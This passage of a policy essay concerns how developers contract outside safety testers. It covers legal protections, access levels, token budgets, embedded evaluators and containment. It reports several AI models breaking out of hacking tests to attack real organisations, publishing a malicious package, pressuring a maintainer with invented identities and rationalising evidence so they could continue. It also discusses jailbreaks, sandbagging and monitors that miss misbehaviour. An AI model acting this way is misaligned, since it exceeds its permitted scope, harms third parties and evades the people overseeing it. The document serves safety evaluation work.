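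Testers also need some protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or losing access. The developer should promise not to take legal action over work that stayed within the agreed scope, even if the findings are embarrassing. The promise should not cover careless handling of dangerous material.

### Who may talk to the tester

Contracts usually restrict what the tester may disclose. A dispute at OpenAI shows that the developer's own employees need clear rules too. On 8 October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety leadership.

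Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In his post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

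According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once had access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

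OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reprinted in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also said there was a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the violations happened more than once and went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and is finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

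The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most people outside the company who discussed the matter believed the researchers. Their belief is not strong evidence, since OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings and outsiders cannot check either account. The two accounts also overlap, because OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for how he communicated with METR and sincerely regarded that as a breach of policy. Whether it was a breach depends on what the policy allowed and what he shared, and neither is public.

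Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the case will probably make other employees more cautious about speaking to evaluators, as Wang warned. Evaluators depend on staff to explain odd results or mention relevant incidents, and nervous staff will tend to answer only the questions they are asked.

Each testing contract should therefore have an annex that names the developer's employees who may speak to the tester and lists the kinds of information they may share without approval. A named person should answer requests for anything else in writing within a day or two. The developer should also give the annex to its own staff and tell the tester promptly if it replaces a contact, so that the work can continue with someone who knows what they may share.

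## Giving the tester enough access, time and information

A competent contractor can follow the specification exactly and still get a lower score than the developer's own staff would. The contractor may have a model that still refuses requests, a basic harness, a small budget, a slow connection or only a few days. Most of these limits make the model look less dangerous than it is. Because this error could hurt people and also makes a release easier, a developer should rule out these causes before relying on a low score.

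### Refusals and hidden reasoning

A test can be inconclusive if the model refuses some of the tasks. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its real ability could be anywhere between 40% and 70%. If the developer's threshold is 50%, the developer can't tell from this test whether the model has reached it.

When a model's refusals affect test results, the best remedy is to give the tester a version with the refusals removed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. A tester who can't get such a version should at least report how many results the refusals affected, as OpenAI recommends.

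A tester also learns more from seeing the model's reasoning along with its answers. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it understand that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it wasn't sandbagging. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples without the incentive. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed this, the main reason to doubt the result.

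OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this kind of access since GPT-5. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's reasoning can help a tester distinguish a refusal or deliberate failure from a real limit. But a monitor reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning failed to flag most of the questions that Astra had been told to fail. Still, a contractor hired to look for deception should be able to see the reasoning.

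### Choosing a harness to fit the claim

A contractor asked only to "measure hacking ability" has to guess which harness to use. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance starts with the claim the tester wants to be able to make.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use | Tools, guidance, budget and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for real use |
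| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared setup and its known limitations |
| The safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

METR's time-horizon tests are meant to compare models, so METR uses the same tasks and a small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. When it expanded the tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models with the new setup. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that a difference in scores comes from the models. But using the same harness may understate what a model could do with better tools.

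When testing safeguards, the tester has to consider what a likely attacker could do. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the harmful hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The institute then used Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, to build a custom harness that kept the jailbreak working over long exchanges. A tester who had tried only simple prompts might have missed how serious the weakness was. But OpenAI also warns that a tester with far more resources than any likely attacker may exaggerate the danger.

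OpenAI acknowledges that drawing out a model's full ability would ideally take a separate harness for each task and model, which is currently impractical. It also leaves open how the harness affects tests of unwanted behaviour. A harness that lets a model work for longer may change what the model does wrong as well as what it can achieve.

The developer should write the claim into the specification and supply its best harness with instructions. METR received a setup guide to Codex for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Without such help, a contractor will spend part of a short testing window working out details that the developer's staff already know.

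### Budgets and repeated attempts

Even with a good harness, a test needs a large enough token budget. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A contractor limited to the smaller budget could have reported a much lower score, and readers could not have told from the score alone that the budget was too small. Testers can check whether performance levels off by running at least a sample of tasks at two or three budgets. If it doesn't, OpenAI advises them to describe the score as performance under that harness and budget, and to call it a lower bound.

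The number of attempts matters too, because a model may succeed only occasionally. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a task that the model solves 2% of the time, the chance in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, so the tester would see no success two times out of three. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 150 attempts.

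| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 2% | If every attempt fails, highest success rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 14% |
| 50 | 64% | 6% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |
| 150 | 95% | 2% |

The last column gives a more honest way to report a failure. A model that succeeds one time in seven could still fail all 20 attempts, so "no successes in 20 attempts" is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task than it sounds.

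Even a 2% success rate can be a concern, because an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying, and will need 50 attempts on average. At 10 million tokens each, that is 500 million tokens, or about $500 if a million tokens cost a dollar. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and soon reach its limit. A contractor with 40 tasks, using 10 million tokens per attempt on a connection that allows a million tokens a minute around the clock, would need five and a half days to make 20 attempts at every task. That just about fits into a one-week window, but 150 attempts at every task would take six weeks. At 100 million tokens per attempt, even 20 attempts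 would take eight weeks. Sharing the connection equally with two other testers would triple all these times.

The contractor may not need 150 attempts at every task. If the model had a 2% chance on each of the 40 tasks, 20 attempts at each would produce about 16 successes in total, enough to reveal the ability. Twenty attempts each may be too few when the release decision depends on a few very hard tasks. A contractor could try every task a few times and then concentrate on those. On the same connection, 150 attempts at each of three decisive tasks would take about three days.

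All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. More attempts help when the model fails by chance, but if the harness lacks a tool the model needs, the model will probably fail 150 times for the same reason.

Before agreeing on a deadline, the developer should do this arithmetic with the contractor and reserve enough capacity for the contractor's use alone. If the developer can't reserve enough, the contractor should run fewer tasks, so that each is done properly, and list the ones it left out.

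### How long testers get

The amount of time testers get is only partly public. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects durations from system cards and testers' own reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so anyone relying on a particular figure should check the original source. The table below adds SecureBio's disclosed time with GPT-6 Astra.

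| Model | Release | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to the system card, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
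| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

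The quotations from METR's reports broadly match the developers' accounts. The two figures for o3 may well agree, because three weeks contain 15 working days. Charnock and colleagues likewise say testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The documented testing windows only partly support this. Those from 2026 are short, but METR already had about a week for each of two models in February 2025. The table also compares different testers doing different work, and developers have not disclosed the times for many other tests. The claim that testing windows are too short is easier to defend than the claim that they have steadily become shorter.

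It isn't clear that any of these testers worked for the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most such evaluations, although METR came close with GPT-5. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers who have one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. They can use existing tests and try basic attacks, but usually can't design a new method, adapt an old one or repeat a test that went wrong.

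Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January, and the model was released on 5 February. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. This was a good decision, because a hurried assessment could have reassured people without much evidence. A contractor with a fee at stake may find it harder to decline.

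A short window is less of a problem when the contractor only has to run tests that already exist. The contractor can install the harness and fix the scoring on an older model weeks before the new one is ready. The developer can then save the final window for running the tests and reading the transcripts.

Testers can also start on an early checkpoint, but should then repeat the most important tests on the final version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

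### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that developers and testers can say what they mean by "access". Each level defines what kind of access testers have to the model and how much information and time they get.

| Level | Access to the model | What it lets a tester find | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions and reading answers and reasoning, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions and filters that the tester can switch off | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of the model's abilities | Misuse of the helpful-only version |
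| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities of those words, and the filters' responses | Abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and more weaknesses in the safeguards | Leaks of methods for bypassing safeguards, or clues to the model's design |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal calculations, deeper forms of retraining, and direct access to the filters | Hidden behaviour and possible sandbagging that AL1 and AL2 could miss | Reconstruction of parts of the model, and more damaging leaks |

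Security specialists call testing through questions and answers *black-box*, testing with a limited view of the internals *grey-box*, and testing with a full view *white-box*. AL1 is black-box access, but testers get much more than an ordinary customer does, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a list of the dangerous subjects in the training data, and details of the safeguards. The paper recommends at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3, so most of the documented tests above were too short to meet even the lowest level.

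AL2 also gives the tester the probabilities of the model's possible next words, which can save a lot of sampling. If a model gives the right one-word answer 2% of the time, a tester at AL1 might need to ask 150 times to see it. At AL2 the tester may be able to read the 2% directly. This access is probably much less useful for long hacking tasks, where success depends on thousands of words and on how the computer responds.

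Fine-tuning lets a tester train the model on examples of a dangerous task and see whether it learns the task quickly, which would suggest that it already had much of the underlying ability. This test matters most when users will also be able to fine-tune the model.

At AL3, testers can inspect the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. They can also change these numbers to see whether the model behaves differently. Researchers have found such methods useful on models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model, so how well it would work in a commercial test is still uncertain.

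A developer can also share more or less information about its own tests. It might tell the tester whether their results agree, describe how it got its results, or share the full reports and transcripts. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that their results agreed. Knowing whether results agree can alert a tester to a large disagreement, but full transcripts would let the tester check whether the developer's test was any good.

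More of one kind of access only sometimes makes up for less of another. Seeing a model's word probabilities can reduce the time a tester needs to get reliable results, but a thousand pages of documents won't help a tester who has only three days to read them. Some flaws, such as a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, are very hard to find from outside even with complete knowledge of the training data.

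Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 for very large advances or when the release decision depends on the results. This last condition doesn't suit contracted testing. The developer nearly always intends to use the results in its release decision, so the condition would nearly always call for AL3, and full white-box access would be excessive for a contractor who is just running a set of biology questions.

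A simpler rule is to give contractors whatever the developer's own staff would use for the same check. If staff would switch off the filters and read the model's reasoning, the contractor should be able to as well. If the developer refuses, it should treat the contractor's result as weaker than an in-house one and say so in the system card.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving testers access. A tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack, or lose control of the account to someone who would. Leaked records of successful jailbreaks would also help attackers. Access can put commercial secrets at risk too, because someone who sees enough word probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's design.

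Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these risks. Testers can use many of the deeper methods through a controlled connection, without holding a copy of the model. Developers can issue accounts that expire automatically, log what each person opens, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Some newer tools let a tester run calculations on data without seeing it, but they are still cumbersome for very large models.

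These protections take staff time, which is often scarce just before a launch. Standard terms and a single liaison can reduce the work but won't eliminate it. A developer that can't spare anyone to support a contractor should probably delay the contract, since the contractor may otherwise spend much of the testing period waiting for access.

Release dates are a weaker excuse for limiting testing time, because the developer chooses them. A longer test can delay a release, and the developer may lose customers to a competitor, but if it knows in March that it will need three weeks of outside testing in June, it can plan for them. Surprise results will sometimes make this impossible, and then the developer has to decide whether the launch or the test is more important.

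Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited connections because they depend on the companies' goodwill. A paid contractor is in a slightly better position because it can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't give it the access it needs, but it can't do much to expand that access once the work has started.

Developers don't control all the resources a tester needs. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A developer that wants a test like this should expect to pay for the materials as well as the tester's time.

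### Working inside the company

Placing testers inside the company allows much deeper access, and can be safer than giving them the same access remotely. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that remote testers need login details that someone could steal. On site, testers can work under supervision on the developer's own computers and leave the material there. They can also talk to the people who built a system, and notice when the documents don't match what happens.

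Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that testers should work inside the company because testing only the final checkpoint comes too late for some risks. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, well before any release. The danger also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which a tester can't see by sending questions to a checkpoint. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells this kind of expertise, but the attack is good evidence for it.

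METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The small scale made the assessment easier to arrange, but one person could examine only a fraction of Anthropic's systems in that time.

OpenAI's first experience was more hurried. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack in July and August 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team was two METR employees and one other researcher. They initially had two days on site, and two more invitations brought the total to six.

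The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Being on site did let the team ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts when the first set proved too limited.

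METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, apparently separate from the investigation. Reuters reported on it in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published in The Straits Times. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

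The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI both revealed previously unknown weaknesses in the companies' monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Keeping ways to evade a monitor secret is clearly justified, but it is harder to justify preventing testers from saying that something is missing.

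These early assessments were short and narrow, but the companies could build on them. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months. They also want developers to give evaluators the same access as employees doing similar work, and to explain any refusal of a request. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like" access.

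Developers worry that evaluators working on site may overhear unrelated secrets and take them to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate workspaces and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough terms, an evaluator might pose less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. Companies already trust thousands of employees on these looser terms, so the proposal seems a good answer to the worry about secrets, although evaluators will still need time from the developer's staff.

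### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

Later in September, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. They included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

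ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ between the four firms, and the table combines them with details from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Mother Jones and the assessors' own announcements.

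| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Training data, code, logs and checkpoints, for agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and whether its monitoring would recognise such behaviour | Free choice of method for the first assessment; a narrower scope overall than METR had proposed |
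| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, raw reasoning and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. This makes it closer to specialist help with the developer's own testing than to independent evaluation. METR's first assessment is much closer to independent evaluation because METR decides what to investigate and how. When ITPro and Infobae reported on the agreements, METR and OpenAI were still discussing the scope of the monitoring assessment.

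Apollo Research has the largest commitment with published staffing. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards attempts to undermine controls, whether tests can provoke such attempts, whether they happen during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal them. This is a big improvement on three people for six days, and it covers several stages of development.

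OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. According to Infobae, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable. It will choose which employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential material through the company. Apollo can publish its conclusions and describe the limits on its work, but OpenAI can restrict the release of supporting evidence.

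Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff start in early December 2026 and stay six weeks, with a more complete assessment planned for 2027. Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

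Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

It is particularly unfortunate that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The strongest argument for embedding evaluators is that dangerous behaviour may appear before release, but the public would learn only about released models. The committee will at least see everything, and its independence from the company's management will matter a lot if the findings are bad.

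Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company control so much of what evaluators can examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the investigations themselves, but concludes that the access isn't what Altman promised. The critics are right about the access, since Transluce itself says that its own is "not comparable" to an employee's.

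OpenAI's control over which employees the evaluators may interview is more worrying than its security screening of evaluators. Screening is fairly normal, and even the inspectors who check countries' nuclear material need the consent of the country they inspect. But a person who knows about a missing set of transcripts can help only if the evaluators can find and question that person.

A developer can use parts of this arrangement in ordinary contracted testing. A contractor who needs the helpful-only model and the raw reasoning could work with them on the developer's premises, with a dedicated connection and a staff member nearby to fix problems. The contractor should also log each request for access, when the developer answered and what it refused, and attach the log to the results.

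## Keeping contracted tests from reaching real systems

A hacking test gives a model tools, a target and a reason to keep trying, usually with the misuse filters switched off. The test is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers. In tests that Irregular built, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems, and in some cases neither the tester nor the developer noticed for months.

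### What failed in Irregular's tests

The incidents Anthropic found all happened in capture-the-flag tests. Irregular built the simulated networks and the fictional companies on them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. But machines that Claude used during the tests were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection until July 2026.

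One company described the test environment, another built it, and nobody checked the result against the description. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* suggests how this could happen. Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled internet access because real attackers have it. A connection that seems normal to a tester may therefore surprise the developer. Irregular calls the access in these tests unintentional, so probably nobody chose it. The company now wants a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with the customer.

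The second fault was that the fictional company in one test shared its name with a real one. Irregular usually checks for this, but it missed a little-known domain. The model's instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses but did not tell the model to stay within those addresses. In some runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company and found the real one instead.

Anthropic eventually counted four incidents. All involved the open connection, but something else in the set-up or the model's situation usually helped lead the model outside the test environment.

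| Model | Runs | What else went wrong | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional company shared its name with a real domain | It recognised that the company was real, continued, and reached a database of customer or business records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The scenario mentioned a software package that did not exist on the public registry | It published a malicious package under that name, which 15 real systems ran |
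| An internal research model | 1 | The model could not reach its intended target | It broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model could not abort its task | It broke into third parties' systems |

Anthropic's first count was lower. In July it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six that had compromised three organisations. Anthropic later said that the AI agents it had used to search for the relevant transcripts had missed a set. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and found the Opus 4.6 run from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search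 found no other cases as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of one in 10,000, a pilot of 100 runs would have had a 1% chance of revealing the problem. Trying to open an outside web page from each test machine would probably have revealed it in minutes.

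Reading transcripts would have been slower. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular says its customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. That leaves little time for a person to read a long transcript.

The two companies describe the extent of the fault differently. Irregular traces the public disclosures to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic reports a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Both could be right if Irregular means one fault in a set-up that several scenarios shared. A customer needs to know whether the fault was in a shared set-up, because it could then also have affected scenarios that nobody has mentioned.

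### Who knew, and when

Irregular did not discover the problem itself. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and Irregular and its other customers heard about it only after that.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest known incident, involving Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found first |
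| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
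| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms that it was affected |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |
| September | Anthropic reports the fourth incident |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's confirmation |

OpenAI described the same combination of faults as Anthropic. Its models believed they had no internet access, and one fictional target had the name of a real domain. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta learned of its case from Irregular and promised a full report once it had the facts. Google's case became public last. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular said it had told the relevant developers in late July. Constantin dates the incidents to May, which fits Google's case but not all of Anthropic's.

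Irregular passed Anthropic's warning on to OpenAI within two days, but it was much less open with the public. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not go into details when asked on 7 August whether other clients were affected. If Irregular had told Google in late July, it already knew that the public list was incomplete. It may well have owed Google confidentiality, but a total without names would have been useful and revealed little.

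Irregular published its own account a week later, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). The account still gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that it contained "a lot of marketing spin". Irregular wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google's confirmation came five weeks later.

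By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations whose systems the models had entered. Neither had detected the intrusion, and without the review they might never have learned of it.

### Why telling the model was not enough

Anthropic initially said that the models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of the simulation, as their prompt encouraged them to do. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it partly withdrew this view, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

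Anthropic ran *resampling* experiments, in which it restarted a model partway through a transcript, changed some of the evidence and watched what the model did next. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool outputs one at a time without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

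Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Clear limits in the prompt are therefore worth the small effort of adding them, but a developer can't rely on them to contain a model. Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test in which the model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These models said they thought they were in a simulation, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Still, 30% is far too high for a developer to rely on a model's good judgement to keep it within its limits.

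Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If the tester is mistaken and the model does have access, the second wording gives it a reason to think that any website it finds must be fake, while the first still instructs it to stay offline.

### When the internet access was deliberate

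The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in July 2026, when it deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker. The prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named some systems that were off limits, but it did not cover what the agents could do on the rest of the internet.

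AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

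These rates are far higher than Irregular's, though the tests were too different for a fair comparison. The gap may be partly because AISI's task was hard and its prompts sometimes contained a mistake that made success seem impossible within the rules. But AISI also saw agents break the rules when they had all the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompts would not have prevented every violation.

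The agents also affected each other outside the test environment. One left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that an agent running another developer's model had exposed an access token for GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that Sol reused it. Separate virtual machines don't keep runs apart if every run can leave things on the same public website. A tester that allows internet access therefore has to find and remove what each run leaves behind.

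AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network. The same behaviour over an ordinary connection might have gone undetected for longer.

### Keeping a test in-house

OpenAI's staff ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, with no contractor involved. They had isolated the test environment from the internet, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a *package-registry proxy*, a server that fetches software for machines without a direct internet connection. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and that the attack involved four accounts on four external services.

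A developer that cancels its contracts and runs all hacking tests itself would therefore avoid misunderstandings with a contractor, but would still need strong containment. The case also shows a risk in an obvious remedy for AISI's problem. If agents need the internet only to download tools, the tester could give them a local store of approved software instead. This is safer than open access, but agents might escape through the server that supplies the store, and a check for open connections may not reveal an unknown flaw in that server.

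In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that people had lumped together several different failures. In his view, they all involved a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

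Irregular replies, in effect, that monitoring a hacking test is hard. Most monitoring tools flag attacks, and a model in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so the few dangerous actions are hard to spot among thousands of legitimate ones. This argument is good when the test includes internet access, but much weaker for a sealed test, where any traffic to a public address is a fault. A simple network rule can detect that traffic, whatever the model is trying to do.

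What the monitor reads also matters. Anthropic tested several new monitors on the transcripts of the incidents. Those that could block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. Such claims don't alter a record of network traffic.

### People who should not have access

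Sealing the test environment protects other people's computers from the model, but it doesn't stop unauthorised people from using the model. A 2026 report described unauthorised access to Claude Mythos through a contractor's worker. If the report is right, the weak point was the worker's access, and even a perfectly sealed capture-the-flag test would not have prevented the breach.

Misuse of a tester's login could have serious consequences because testers often receive models with fewer safeguards. A developer can issue accounts that expire, limit what each one can open, and watch for use at odd times or from unexpected places. Each tester should have a separate login so that the developer can tell who used it and withdraw one person's access. The developer should also ask which subcontractors and temporary staff will work on the test, because the company that signs the contract may not employ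 everyone who sees the model.

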